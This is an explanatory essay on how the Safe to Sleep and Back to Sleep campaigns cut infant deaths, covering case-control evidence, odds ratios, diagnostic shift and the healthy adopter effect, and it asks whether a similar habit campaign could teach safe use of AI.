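# The Safe to Sleep Campaign as a Precedent for Public Campaigns on Safe Use of AI

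## The infant sleep campaign and the question it raises for AI

Safe to Sleep is a US public health campaign whose main instruction to parents and other caregivers is to place babies on their backs for every sleep, including naps, until their first birthday. It began in 1994 as Back to Sleep, a few years after similar campaigns in New Zealand, Australia and Britain. Around the time of these campaigns, sudden unexplained infant deaths fell by half or more in many countries, and by about 80 percent in some.

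AI systems such as ChatGPT answer questions in ordinary language and increasingly carry out tasks for their users. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Could a campaign teach AI users a few safe habits, as the infant sleep campaigns taught parents, and would that reduce harm? The answer depends partly on how much of the fall in infant deaths those campaigns caused, and on whether the conditions that made the advice work for parents also hold for people who use AI.

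### The deaths and the babies at risk

Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) is the death of a baby under one year old that stays unexplained after an autopsy, an examination of the scene and a review of the medical history. The National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD), the US government institute that leads Safe to Sleep, adopted that definition in 1989. NICHD's *Campaign History* traces the term to 1969. In Britain the usual name was cot death. A doctor or coroner diagnoses SIDS only after finding no other cause, so the number of SIDS deaths depends partly on how thoroughly officials investigate.

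Partly for that reason, US agencies also count a wider category, sudden unexpected infant death (SUID). According to *About SUID and SIDS*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), SUID covers SIDS, accidental suffocation in a sleeping environment and deaths of unknown cause. About 3,700 US babies died in these ways in 2022. CDC's *Data and Statistics for SUID and SIDS* attributes 1,529 of these deaths to SIDS, 1,131 to unknown causes and 1,040 to accidental suffocation or strangulation in bed. The three categories are not sharply separated. If a coroner records a death as suffocation that would once have been recorded as SIDS, the SIDS count falls but the number of deaths does not. This change, called a diagnostic shift, makes it harder to tell how many lives a campaign saved.

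Most SIDS deaths occur in the first six months of life. NICHD's *SIDS by Baby's Age* puts 72 percent of them in months one to four and more than 90 percent before six months. A parent therefore has to keep up the safe habit for less than a year.

*Characteristics of Sudden Unexpected Infant Deaths* (Riehle-Colarusso et al., 2026) describes 4,861 SUIDs from 2020 to 2024. Of the babies who died, 57 percent were boys and 69 percent had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Black and Native American babies die in disproportionate numbers. At least 73 percent of the deaths involved some unsafe feature of the baby's sleep. Many babies who live also sleep with loose blankets or in a parent's bed, and data on deaths alone cannot show how much more common these things were among the babies who died.

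### From a Dutch lecture to Safe to Sleep

In the Netherlands, front sleeping was a fairly new habit when doctors began to suspect a link with cot death. *Sleeping position for infants and cot death in The Netherlands 1985-91* (Engelberts, Burgmeijer and colleagues, 1993) reports that Dutch parents traditionally used other positions until the early 1970s. In October 1987 a much publicized lecture raised the possible link, and parents began returning to the older positions. NICHD dates the first advice from Dutch medical societies to 1988, so the change seems to have started with the lecture and its press coverage, before the profession had agreed on its advice.

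Three countries followed in 1991. New Zealand's program began in February and addressed three risks its researchers had identified: front sleeping, smoking by mothers and not breastfeeding. In Australia, according to the *SIDS impact case study* by the country's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), researchers first told the families in their own study. From May, they warned each family of the danger of front sleeping after recording how the baby usually slept. The National SIDS Council of Australia launched a public campaign in June, and a national meeting in July recommended that healthy infants should not sleep on their fronts.

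Anne Diamond, a daytime television host, did much to bring about the British campaign. Her four-month-old son died in July 1991 after she put him down on his stomach. Diamond flew to New Zealand with a documentary crew, met the researchers there, and came home to lobby ministers together with the charity now called The Lullaby Trust, whose account is the source here. The charity had been preparing a campaign for October but could not afford to reach every household. In December the Department of Health launched Back to Sleep, with two weeks of television and magazine publicity, a letter to all doctors and nursing officers, and a leaflet for every new parent. By the charity's account, deaths had begun to fall as early as 1989, as word of the British research spread, so the launch date is a poor marker of when parents first heard the advice.

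The American Academy of Pediatrics recommended in 1992 that babies sleep on their backs or sides. The Back to Sleep campaign followed in 1994. NICHD and its partners mailed materials to members of the pediatricians' and obstetricians' associations, to every US hospital with a newborn nursery, and to clinics of the federal nutrition program for women, infants and children. They also sent announcements to 6,700 radio stations and 1,000 television stations. The Academy then narrowed its advice. In 1996 it preferred the back as the position with the lowest risk, and in 2000 it stressed that the side position carried some risk. In 2005, 13 years after its first recommendation, it gave the best-known version of the advice, which is to place babies only on their backs for every sleep.

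Companies and childcare workers later helped spread the message. Gerber printed it on boxes of rice cereal in 1997, outreach to more than 250,000 childcare centers and homes began in 1998, and Pampers put it on diapers in 1999. In 2012 NICHD renamed the campaign Safe to Sleep and widened it to cover the whole sleeping environment and the risk of suffocation.

The campaign's current status is unclear. MPR News' *NIH cuts baby 'Safe to Sleep' team. Here's what parents should know* (2025) reports that on April 1, 2025, the government closed the NICHD communications office behind the campaign. A former deputy director said the office had distributed millions of publications a year. The National Institutes of Health, NICHD's parent agency, said it had not made a final decision about the campaign. The campaign's website remains online, and NICHD's *About Safe Infant Sleep* still describes the institute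 as the campaign's leader.

### A habit that no product enforced

A default is what happens when nobody makes a new choice. A habit default is what a person does without deciding each time, such as locking a phone by hand before putting it down. A product default is what a product does unless the user changes a setting, such as a phone locking itself after a minute.

Back sleeping was a default that depended on parents' habits. A tired parent putting a baby in a crib at three in the morning follows habit rather than reconsidering the epidemiology. A crib cannot enforce back sleeping, since a baby can be laid on its front in it just as easily. The companies that joined the US campaign spread the message on their packaging, but parents still had to place the baby on its back themselves.

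People whom parents already trusted did much of the teaching. *Renewed Attention Needed for Prevention of Sudden Unexpected Death in Infancy* (Kanits, L'Hoir and colleagues, 2021) describes how parents in the Netherlands hear the safe sleep advice from midwives, maternity carers and child health centers. The US mailings to hospitals and doctors' associations also relied on people parents trusted. Birth is an unusually good time to reach parents, because most meet a nurse, midwife or doctor within days and are likely to be listening. The weakness of a default that relies on habit is that someone has to teach it to each new group of parents. Kanits and colleagues warn that parents and professionals can become less attentive to the advice when deaths become rare.

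### What a comparable campaign for AI users would teach

A campaign on this model would give ordinary people advice about a few routine situations. It would not try to explain how AI works, any more than a leaflet for new parents explains the physiology of sleep. Four habits are plausible candidates:

- When in distress, turn to a person. Someone who has been confiding in a chatbot late at night would call a friend, a relative or a crisis line.
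- Call back before paying. AI can imitate a familiar voice, so a person who gets an urgent request for money would hang up and ring the supposed caller on a number they already have.
- Check before acting on medical advice. Before changing a dose or putting off a visit because of an AI system's answer, the user would ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist.
- Limit what an AI agent can reach. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as sending email, editing files or buying things. Its user would give it access to the one folder or account that the task needs.

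These habits vary in how closely they resemble back sleeping. Calling back is probably the closest, since it has a clear trigger and a single action that is the same every time. It also protects people who have never used a chatbot, because the fraudster is the one using the AI. Checking medical advice takes more judgment, because nobody will phone a pharmacist about every answer and the user has to decide which answers matter. The habit for distress has to work when a person may be least able to follow a rule. People mostly limit an agent's reach when they set it up, and at that point the habit is hard to separate from the product's default settings.

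AI companies can change a product for all its users at once, which crib makers never could. If a company can ship an agent that asks for confirmation before it deletes anything, teaching a billion people to set this up themselves looks slower. But product defaults also have gaps. A chatbot's maker can't control which software a fraudster uses, and a setting that sends users to a human helper does nothing if they close the window. It is therefore an open question how much the safe use of AI should depend on users' habits, a question that hardly arose for infant sleeping position.

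The starting conditions differ in other ways too. New AI users have no equivalent of the midwife who advises new parents, and most just open an app. They would also need to keep up safe habits for as long as they use AI, while parents need theirs for about a year. Dutch parents could return to something earlier generations had done. Turning to a friend when distressed and asking a doctor are also old habits, but there is no older custom to revive for handling an AI agent.

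A habit campaign of this sort asks people to do something different at home and succeeds if fewer people come to harm, whereas a campaign for regulation asks them to sign petitions, vote or write to a legislator and succeeds if the law changes. The two can overlap. Diamond and the charity lobbied the British government in 1991, but they wanted money and authority for a message to parents.

### How researchers trace a cause and count a harm

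Doctors had to compare many babies to learn that front sleeping was dangerous, and the deaths were too rare for the simplest method, which is to follow a group of newborns and see which ones die. Riehle-Colarusso and colleagues report a US rate of 100.9 sudden unexpected infant deaths per 100,000 live births in 2022, or about one baby in a thousand. At that rate, a researcher who followed 10,000 newborns for a year would expect about ten deaths, too few to say much about sleeping position.

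A case-control study avoids this problem by starting from the deaths. Researchers collect cases (babies who died) and controls (similar babies who did not), and compare how the two groups slept. *Changing infants' sleep position increases risk of sudden infant death syndrome* (1999) is based on the New Zealand Cot Death Study, which compared 485 infants who died of SIDS between 1987 and 1990 with 1,800 controls from across the country.

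The usual result of such a study is an odds ratio, which is the odds of exposure among the cases divided by the odds among the controls. In an invented example, 60 of 100 babies who died had been sleeping on their fronts, compared with 30 of 100 controls. The odds of front sleeping are 60/40, or 1.5, among the cases and 30/70, or about 0.43, among the controls, so the odds ratio is 3.5. For a rare outcome, an odds ratio of 3.5 means that the exposure multiplies the risk by about 3.5. *Sudden infant death syndrome prevention*, a review of the evidence, gives odds ratios from 2.3 to 13.1 for front sleeping compared with back sleeping, after adjustment for other differences between the babies and their families.

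To estimate how many deaths it could prevent, a health ministry needs the attributable fraction, not the odds ratio alone. If the exposure causes the deaths, this fraction is the share of cases that would not occur without it. A standard estimate multiplies the share of cases with the exposure by (odds ratio − 1) / odds ratio. In the invented example this is 0.6 × 2.5/3.5, or about 43 percent. Even a very dangerous habit has a small attributable fraction if hardly anyone has it, so a campaign against it would save few lives.

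Both figures can be misleading once advice is public, because families at low risk are more likely to follow it, a bias called the healthy adopter effect. These families may smoke less and see doctors more often, so the benefits of those habits can be mistaken for benefits of back sleeping.

To learn whether deaths are falling, a country needs public health surveillance, which is the routine counting of cases in a known population. Birth records provide the population, and death certificates provide the cases. In the United States, a CDC registry adds detail about how each baby died. It began with five jurisdictions in 2009 and, according to Riehle-Colarusso and colleagues, now covers 32 and captures about two in five sudden unexpected infant deaths (SUIDs). The Dutch also track sleep habits, and Kanits and colleagues count 11 national surveys of infant sleep from 1987 onward.

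Much of the harm that an AI campaign would target is diffuse, spread so thinly over many people or uses that no single case reveals its cause. A single SIDS death didn't reveal its cause either, but SIDS had a name, a definition and a place in the national statistics, so researchers could gather several hundred deaths and look for what they had in common. A death certificate for an overdose, however, does not record what the person had asked a chatbot the night before. If, for illustration, one in a million of OpenAI's 1.2 billion users came to serious harm in a given week, that would be 1,200 people scattered across the world. Their cases would be recorded as fraud, suicide or medication error, and a typical hospital or police force would see at most one of them.

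## How case-control studies showed that front sleeping was dangerous

A New York doctor warned about front sleeping in 1944, nearly fifty years before the campaigns. Other doctors rejected the warning, and from the mid-1950s many of them told parents to put babies on their fronts.

### An early warning and its rebuttal

For centuries people had blamed sudden infant deaths on overlying, in which an adult sharing the bed, usually the mother, rolls onto the baby. By the 1940s autopsies had led pathologists to think that overlying explained few of these deaths, and they looked for other ways a baby might suffocate by accident. Harold Abramson reported in 1944 that about two-thirds of the babies who seemed to have suffocated had been lying face down, although most babies then slept in other positions. New York State's health department then warned parents against the front position, but the campaign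 was brief, according to *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005).

Paul Woolley, a pediatrician, published the rebuttal in 1945. He had covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and measured the oxygen in the air they breathed. The oxygen level fell only when he used a rubber sheet, and the babies moved if something obstructed their breathing. Woolley also complained that the suffocation theory made parents feel guilty. *Historical Perspectives* (2019), a chapter in a guide to investigating child deaths, quotes his view that doctors should assure bereaved parents that nothing they could have done would have saved the child. He called leaving them with a clear conscience a duty "secondary only to saving the patient".

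The idea that nothing parents did could change the outcome understandably appealed to Woolley's colleagues, after centuries in which courts and doctors had accused mothers. But it left doctors with no advice to give future parents. Woolley's experiment also tested only Abramson's explanation, suffocation. Babies might still have been dying more often on their fronts for some other reason, but doctors lost interest in that possibility when they lost interest in the suffocation theory.

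Abramson had no control group, and neither did Lester Adelson and Eleanor Kinney, who in 1956 listed the position of 126 young children who had died suddenly. They recorded 65 as lying on their fronts and drew no conclusion. It would have been hard to draw one, because nobody had counted how many healthy babies slept on their fronts. A count of 65 out of 126 would be alarming if a tenth of healthy babies slept that way, but unremarkable if half did.

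### How experts came to recommend the front

In the 1955 edition of *Baby and Child Care*, the best-selling American guide for parents, Benjamin Spock recommended that babies sleep on their backs. In the 1956 edition, he recommended that they sleep on their fronts. Testing Treatments' *Advice on babies’ sleeping position* quotes his reasons. He thought a baby on its back was more likely to choke if it vomited and would flatten one side of its head by always turning the same way, so it was "preferable to accustom a baby to sleeping on his stomach from the start".

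Many other writers gave the same advice as Spock. Gilbert and colleagues read 83 books and pamphlets on infant care that were available to British parents and professionals between 1940 and 2002. Only one text from before 1954, published in 1943, favored front sleeping, but a substantial share of those from 1954 to 1988 did. Some writers added that front sleeping reduced wind or made breathing easier. A few disagreed, including one who in 1966 called it an "American fashion" and thought the danger of suffocation was too great to justify it.

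Dutch doctors began recommending front sleeping later. *The Politics of Cot Death* (Robinson, 2003), an article for a maternity campaign group's journal, traces the change to a 1971 congress in Vienna, where two pediatricians spoke in favor of it. Newspapers repeated the advice the next year. By 1986, according to Robinson, the Dutch cot death rate had tripled from a very low level. In a Dutch study of the early 1980s, 62 percent of the healthy comparison babies slept on their fronts.

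The people who gave this advice had not compared front sleepers with back sleepers. Spock seems to have been right about head shape. *Effect of sleep position in term healthy newborns* (Priyadarshi, Balachander and Sankar, 2022) pooled six studies and estimated that back sleeping multiplies the odds of a flattened head by about 2.8, though the flattening usually goes away as the child grows. He was wrong about choking. The Lullaby Trust's research summary, *Sleeping Position*, cites a study of 111 babies in which those on their backs did spit up, but without serious breathing trouble. Parents may also have liked the front position because babies sleep longer in it.

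### Two early studies and a gap of sixteen years

The first researchers to record the sleeping position of both dead and living babies worked in London from 1958 to 1961 and published in 1965. A second team, in Northern Ireland, published in 1970. Gilbert and colleagues later combined the two teams' results and obtained an odds ratio of 2.93 for front sleeping compared with back sleeping. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of values plausible given the data, ran from 1.15 to 7.47.

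Nobody made that calculation in 1970. Froggatt, who led the Northern Irish study, doubted his own result because it held for the babies' usual sleeping position but not for the position in which parents found them dead. In the United States, Bergman reported that 85 percent of SIDS victims in a large study had been on their fronts and said, without giving a figure for comparison, that this was much the same as among babies in general. Gilbert and colleagues suspect that this discouraged others from studying the subject. They found no comparison of sleeping positions published between 1970 and 1986, although several researchers collected the data during those years and didn't publish them.

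During the same period, front sleeping became more common in several countries and recorded SIDS deaths rose. British observers reasonably attributed the rise to a change in diagnosis, because SIDS had become a registrable cause of death only in 1971 and doctors were using it for deaths they would once have called respiratory. The pediatrician Susan Beal visited more than 500 bereaved families in South Australia between 1973 and 1990. She saw that the death rate was highest among babies who slept on their fronts, and began publishing on this in 1984.

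Many researchers also made the danger harder to detect by comparing front sleepers with all other babies instead of with back sleepers alone. Side sleeping carries some risk too, partly because babies roll from their sides onto their fronts, so including side sleepers in the comparison group made front sleeping look less dangerous by comparison. When studies were pooled using this comparison, the evidence did not become statistically significant until 1986, after five studies.

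It is debatable whether the evidence available in 1970 would have justified new advice. The lower end of the confidence interval, 1.15, is close to no effect, and the London figures compare the positions coroners recorded for dead babies with the usual positions of living ones. Gilbert and colleagues accept that doctors might have judged the results too weak to act on, but argue that a proper review would have prompted more studies, and sooner.

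### Avon, New Zealand and Tasmania

Three groups of researchers then produced the evidence that did most to change the advice in Britain, New Zealand and Australia. The table gives their results. The odds ratio for Avon can be calculated from the two percentages beside it.

| Study | Front sleepers among babies who died | Front sleepers among comparison babies | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avon, England, 1987–89 | 93% of 67 | 58% of 131 | about 9.6 |
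| New Zealand, 1987–88 | 73% of 128 | 43% of 503 | 3.5 |
| Tasmania (cohort), 1988–90 | 60% of 15 | 33% of 2,534 | 4.5, after matching |

Researchers in Avon, the county around Bristol, visited bereaved parents within days of the death. For each baby who had died, they chose controls of the same age from the same health visitor's list. Health visitors are nurses who call on families with young children, so the controls lived in the same neighborhoods and saw the same professionals. Only 1 percent of the babies who died had been sleeping on their backs, compared with 18 percent of the controls. The babies who died had also been wrapped more heavily than the controls.

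The New Zealand researchers drew their controls from hospital births in areas with about 80 percent of the country's births. They asked the parents of each control how they had put the baby down for one particular sleep, which is easier to compare with the last sleep of a baby who died than a general habit is. *Results from the first year of the New Zealand cot death study* (1991) gives an odds ratio of 3.53 for front sleeping, with a confidence interval from 2.26 to 5.54. The odds ratio for babies whose mothers smoked 20 or more cigarettes a day was higher, at 5.06. *Changing infants' sleep position increases risk of sudden infant death syndrome* uses all three years of data and adjusts for other risks. It gives an odds ratio of 4.6 for babies whose parents usually laid them on their fronts and did so for the last sleep.

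Both studies relied on what parents said after a death. A parent whose baby has just died may remember the evening differently from a parent whose baby is well, a problem called recall bias. The Tasmanian researchers avoided it by enrolling babies whom a score at birth had marked as high-risk and recording how each one slept before any death occurred. *Prospective cohort study of prone sleeping position and sudden infant death syndrome* (1991) reports 23 SIDS deaths among 3,110 babies. The researchers knew the sleeping position of only 15 of the babies who died, so the confidence interval around their odds ratio of 4.47 is wide, from 1.30 to 15.43. A case-control study of 42 deaths that they ran alongside it found an odds ratio of 3.45.

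Fama, in *Post #4 Back-to-Sleep Series*, a critical essay on the evidence for back sleeping, objects that the Tasmanian team asked about sleeping position only once, when the babies were about five weeks old, while most of the deaths came after ten weeks. Those facts are right, but they do little to weaken the case against front sleeping. If some parents later changed their baby's position, and did so equally often whether or not the baby went on to die, the records would mix the two groups and make front sleeping look less dangerous than it was. The small number of deaths is a more serious weakness, though later data partly fixed it. By 1995 the cohort had grown to more than 9,600 babies, of whom 37 had died of SIDS. Front sleepers made up 37 percent of the babies who died and 14 percent of the rest.

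### How many of the deaths front sleeping could explain

The Avon and New Zealand results supply both of the numbers that go into the attributable fraction:

attributable fraction = share of cases exposed × (1 − 1/odds ratio)

The Avon babies show how the formula works. Of the 67 who died, about 62 had been on their fronts and 5 had not. Among the controls, front sleepers outnumbered the others by 58 to 42. If front sleeping were no more dangerous than other positions, the deaths should have split in the same proportion, so 5 deaths among the other babies would imply about 7 among front sleepers, rather than 62. The formula attributes the remaining 55 deaths, roughly five-sixths of the total, to front sleeping. Calculating from the percentages gives 0.93 × (1 − 1/9.6), or about 83 percent.

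That figure depends heavily on the five babies who died in some other position. If three more of the babies who died had been in another position, the odds ratio would have been about 5.3 and the fraction about 72 percent. The New Zealand data give a lower estimate, 0.73 × (1 − 1/3.53), or about 52 percent. Either figure is very large for a single habit that costs nothing to change.

The share of deaths attributable to front sleeping was so large before the campaign because the position was both dangerous and common. In a study of three English regions from 1993 to 1995, after the campaign, 16 percent of the babies who died had slept on their fronts, compared with 3 percent of controls. The odds ratio was still about 6, but the attributable share had dropped to about 13 percent because few babies slept that way any more. To calculate this share, researchers need to know how common the exposure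 was among people who were harmed and people who weren't. They do not yet have studies that measure this for users of AI systems.

Even with an attributable fraction of 83 percent, the risk to each child can be tiny. Britain's SIDS rate in 1989 was about 2 per 1,000 births, so nearly every baby who slept on its front survived. Fama suspects that back sleeping may be unnecessary for the vast majority of healthy full-term babies. In one sense that is true of any precaution against a rare event, but nobody could tell beforehand which babies would die, so the advice had to go to everyone.

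### The healthy adopter effect

Gilbert and colleagues searched for every study that compared the sleeping positions of SIDS victims and healthy babies. They screened 2,897 papers and kept 40, none of which was a randomized trial. When they pooled the studies from before the advice changed, the odds ratio for front compared with back sleeping was 2.95 (interval 1.69 to 5.15). For studies from afterward, it was 6.91 (interval 4.63 to 10.32). The reviewers argue that the ratio rose because of a change in which families used which position, since babies' bodies had presumably not changed in a few years.

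An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that front sleeping triples every baby's risk of dying, and that 200,000 families are split evenly into a low-risk group and a high-risk group, where smoking and poverty are more common. Among babies who sleep on their backs, 1 in 10,000 die in the low-risk group and 4 in 10,000 in the high-risk group. Among babies who sleep on their fronts, the rates are 3 and 12 in 10,000. Suppose also that 80 percent of low-risk families and 40 percent of high-risk families follow doctors' current advice, whatever it is.

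While doctors recommend front sleeping, 80,000 low-risk and 40,000 high-risk babies sleep on their fronts, and 72 of them die (24 low-risk and 48 high-risk). Another 20,000 low-risk and 60,000 high-risk babies sleep on their backs, and 26 of them die (2 low-risk and 24 high-risk). Doctors then reverse their advice, and the same families follow it at the same rates as before.

| | Doctors recommend the front | Doctors recommend the back |
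|---|---|---|
| Deaths among front sleepers | 72 of 120,000 | 78 of 80,000 |
| Deaths among back sleepers | 26 of 80,000 | 24 of 120,000 |
| Apparent increase in risk from front sleeping | 1.8 times | 4.9 times |

The true figure is 3 in both periods. In the first, front sleeping looks safer than it is because so many low-risk babies sleep that way. In the second, most of the families who still put their babies to sleep on their fronts are high-risk, and the other risks these babies face make front sleeping look more dangerous than it is.

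The real studies also tended to find smaller odds ratios when front sleeping was more common among the controls. Gilbert and colleagues mention two other possible explanations, that bereaved parents misreported a position they knew was discouraged and that researchers were slow to publish results that contradicted current advice. Fama emphasizes the first explanation. In US records of 11,717 infant deaths from 2004 to 2014, caregivers said they had placed 22.5 percent of the babies on their fronts, but 39.7 percent were found on their fronts. Some had rolled over, but some parents had probably misremembered or hidden what they did. Underreporting front sleeping makes the odds ratio too low if only bereaved parents do it, but too high if the parents of healthy babies do it more.

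The older studies should be more persuasive to anyone who doubts that front sleeping causes deaths. Their odds ratios are smaller, but they come from a time when doctors still approved of front sleeping, parents had little reason to conceal it, and the healthy adopter effect made it look safer than it was. Under those conditions, a weaker danger might not have shown up at all. Doctors face the same difficulty when they check the safety of their own advice by observing the people who follow it.

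Not every study from that period showed a danger. In a southern California study covering 1989 to 1992, 67 percent of the babies who died usually slept on their fronts, as did 68 percent of the controls. The researchers had matched each control to a case by birth date, hospital, sex and race. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that such close matching can hide an effect, because families who share a hospital and a background have probably received and followed the same advice. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. *Case-control study of sudden infant death syndrome in Lithuania, 1997–2000* (Bubnaitienė, Kalėdienė and Kėvalas, 2005) also found no added risk from front sleeping. However, none of the 35 babies who died and only 4 percent of the 145 controls slept that way, which is too few to measure the risk reliably.

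This evidence is still weak by the usual standards of medicine. Priyadarshi and colleagues pooled 26 studies and found that back sleeping roughly halves the odds of SIDS compared with front and side sleeping together, but they graded the certainty of the evidence as low to very low. A randomized trial would settle the matter, but *Sudden infant death syndrome prevention* describes one as very unlikely for ethical reasons. The case for a causal link rests instead on agreement between studies from many countries, on the Tasmanian records made before the deaths, and on the fall in deaths after parents changed their babies' sleeping position.

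### Acting before anyone knew the mechanism

The campaigns began without an explanation of how front sleeping kills. *Factors potentiating the risk of sudden infant death syndrome* (1993), published two years after Australia's campaign started, stated that the mechanism was unknown. Peter Fleming, who had led the Avon study, concluded with Blair and Pease in *Why or how does the prone sleep position increase the risk...* (2017) that no single mechanism fully explains the deaths and that several probably interact.

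Physiologists have found that a baby on its front is harder to rouse and loses less heat. In this position, growing preterm babies also increase their breathing less in response to extra carbon dioxide. *SIDS Sudden Infant and Early Childhood Death* (2018), a textbook, also lists lower oxygen levels in the brain and changes in the control of heart rate and blood pressure. The longer sleep that parents noticed may come from the same difficulty waking that makes the position dangerous.

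One theory is that a baby lying face down in soft bedding rebreathes its own exhaled air, so that carbon dioxide builds up, and dies if nothing wakes it. This would partly vindicate Abramson. According to the textbook, however, nobody has physiological measurements from babies who died that would confirm it. Under a broader model, the triple risk hypothesis of 1994, SIDS occurs when a vulnerable baby at a critical stage of development is exposed to an outside stress such as front sleeping. The 1993 Tasmanian analysis fits this model, because a recent illness multiplied the odds of SIDS by 5.7 among front sleepers but made no significant difference among babies in other positions.

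The textbook also reports adjusted odds ratios between 8.7 and 45.4 for babies who are placed on their fronts or roll onto their fronts, and an especially high danger for babies unused to the position. This is a strong reason to insist that every caregiver put babies on their backs for every sleep. A baby used to sleeping on its back may be in more danger when a grandparent puts it on its front for one nap than it would be if it always slept on its front.

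Researchers who started from a supposed mechanism had less success in finding advice that worked than those who counted how babies slept. In 1972 Alfred Steinschneider proposed that long pauses in breathing led to SIDS, and many parents soon used home monitors to detect them. In 1982 Fleming and colleagues reported that such pauses did not predict SIDS, and deaths did not fall as monitors spread. It later emerged that the mother of two babies in Steinschneider's paper had murdered them. Woolley had also reasoned from mechanism when he argued that Abramson's warning was mistaken because babies do not suffocate in blankets.

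### What the earlier advice cost

The campaigns of the 1990s asked parents to stop putting babies to sleep on their fronts, which doctors had recommended for decades. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that this advice led to about 11,000 SIDS deaths in England and Wales from 1974 to 1991, or nearly 12 a week. They assume that without the advice the SIDS rate after the first month of life would have been 0.6 per 1,000 births, as it was in the year after the British campaign, and they count the deaths above that level. For the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia, they put the excess at 50,000 or more.

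The reviewers call their estimate crude. It rests on the strong assumption that advice about sleeping position caused the whole difference between the old rate and the new one, although other things changed too, including how warmly parents wrapped their babies. Even if the advice accounted for only half of the difference, the British figure would be about 5,500, which is a terrible result for a recommendation that nobody had tested.

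This history also affects how far the campaigns can serve as a model. They had so many deaths to prevent partly because experts had helped make front sleeping so normal that 58 percent of healthy babies in Avon slept that way. Those experts also already knew that parents would change how they put a baby to bed on professional advice, because parents had done so once before.

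## What death records say about the campaigns' effect

SIDS deaths in England and Wales fell by two-thirds in four years, from 1,597 in 1988 to 531 in 1992. The Avon and New Zealand results had implied that front sleeping caused more than half of SIDS deaths in the late 1980s, so a steep fall was expected once parents stopped putting babies to sleep on their fronts. But no country kept a group of parents from hearing the advice, so nobody knows directly how many babies would have died without it. Coroners may have recorded some SIDS deaths under other causes, and some babies would have survived anyway because fewer mothers smoked and medical care was improving.

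### Where the 80 percent figure comes from

A table from NCEMCH, a US center for education in maternal and child health, compares national SIDS rates in 1990 and 2005. In England and Wales the rate fell 82 percent, from 1.7 to 0.30 deaths per 1,000 births. It also fell 82 percent in Norway and the Netherlands, 81 percent in Scotland and 83 percent in Ireland. The fall was smaller in New Zealand (72 percent), Canada (70 percent), the United States (58 percent) and Japan (47 percent). "Up to about 80 percent" therefore fairly describes the fall in the countries that did best over those fifteen years, counting only deaths that officials labeled SIDS.

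The decline is smaller when measured over a shorter period. ISPID's *International Infant Mortality Statistics*, a table kept by an international society for research on infant death, gives a rate for England and Wales of 0.61 in 1995, 64 percent below 1990. The rest of the improvement came over the next ten years, when much else about infancy was also changing. Percentages also don't show how common the deaths were at the start. The Dutch rate fell from 0.56 to 0.10, or about one fewer death for every 2,200 births. In Ireland, where the rate fell by almost the same percentage, there was one fewer death for every 550 births.

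The Lullaby Trust's *Then and now* reports a fall of 81 percent but gives no starting year. The charity's rates, 2.35 per 1,000 in the 1980s and 0.28 now, imply a fall of 88 percent. The charity also counts 31,951 lives saved since the 1991 campaign, which is more than 900 a year. Annual deaths in England and Wales fell by a total of 1,066 between 1988 and 1992, so the charity seems to credit the campaign with nearly all of the improvement. *SIDS prevention*, a notice from New Zealand's health quality commission (HQSC), reports Edwin Mitchell and Peter Blair's estimate that changes in sleeping position had saved over 3,000 lives in that country. Any such total depends on a guess about what the death rate would otherwise have been.

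*Sudden Infant Death Syndrome Mortality Trends and Socioeconomic Inequalities Worldwide* estimates that SIDS mortality fell 59 percent worldwide from 1991 to 2021. The estimate for 1991 runs from about 45,000 to 114,000 deaths, a range too wide to support much of a conclusion.

### Deaths that moved to another category

In the United States, the size of the fall depends heavily on which deaths one counts. *National and State Trends in Sudden Unexpected Infant Death* (Erck Lambert, Parks and Shapiro-Mendoza, 2018) reports rates for all three categories of SUID from 1990 to 2015, in deaths per 100,000 births.

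| Recorded cause | 1990 | 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIDS | 130.3 | 39.3 | −91.0 |
| Unknown cause | 20.9 | 30.0 | +9.1 |
| Suffocation or strangulation in bed | 3.4 | 23.0 | +19.6 |
| All SUID | 154.6 | 92.4 | −62.2 |

SIDS fell by 70 percent and SUID, which includes SIDS, fell by 40 percent. Rises in the other two SUID categories offset nearly a third of the fall in SIDS. Much of that rise is probably diagnostic shift, in which deaths that would once have been recorded as SIDS are assigned to another category.

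Most of the shift in how deaths were recorded came after the big fall in deaths. From 1990 to 1998, when parents changed their habits, SIDS fell by 50.9 percent and SUID by 44.6 percent, so the two measures show similar declines. From 1999 to 2015, SIDS fell by another 35.8 percent, but SUID fell by only 7.2 percent while recorded suffocation nearly tripled. A reader who looked only at SIDS would think the campaign kept working well for another decade and a half.

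*Changes in the classification of sudden unexpected infant deaths* (Malloy and MacDorman, 2005) compares SIDS with all postneonatal deaths, meaning deaths from any cause between one month and one year of age. Relabeling a death doesn't change this total. Between 1999 and 2001 the SIDS rate fell by 17.4 percent, but the total postneonatal death rate did not change significantly. Increases in deaths attributed to suffocation and unknown causes were large enough to account for about 90 percent of the fall in SIDS.

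Some of this change came from how deaths were recorded. When an investigation takes a long time, a doctor or coroner may file a death certificate with the cause "pending", and if nobody amends it in time, the national system counts the cause as unknown. Erck Lambert and colleagues mention that this happened in California in 2000 and 2001, which made the SIDS rate artificially low. They also think that more standardized investigations led officials to diagnose suffocation more often. But more babies may also have actually suffocated, since the share of babies who shared a sleep surface rose from 6.5 percent in 1993 to 13.5 percent in 2010.

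Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Müller-Nordhorn, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *International time trends in sudden unexpected infant death, 1969–2012*, collected records from 52 national statistical offices. On average, officials labeled 30 to 40 percent of sudden unexpected infant deaths as SIDS in the early 1970s, 83 percent in 1994, and 60 to 70 percent afterward. In 2010 the share ranged from zero in Estonia to 100 percent in Austria. The growing use of the term before 1994 would have made SIDS appear to rise even if sudden infant deaths had not become more common, so in some countries part of the "epidemic" that the campaigns ended was probably an artifact too.

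Coroners' renaming of deaths cannot alone explain the early fall in SIDS, at least in Britain, because renaming would have left the total number of deaths unchanged. Between 1990 and 1995, SIDS in England and Wales fell by 1.09 deaths per 1,000 births and all postneonatal deaths fell by 1.3, according to the ISPID table.

### When the deaths began to fall

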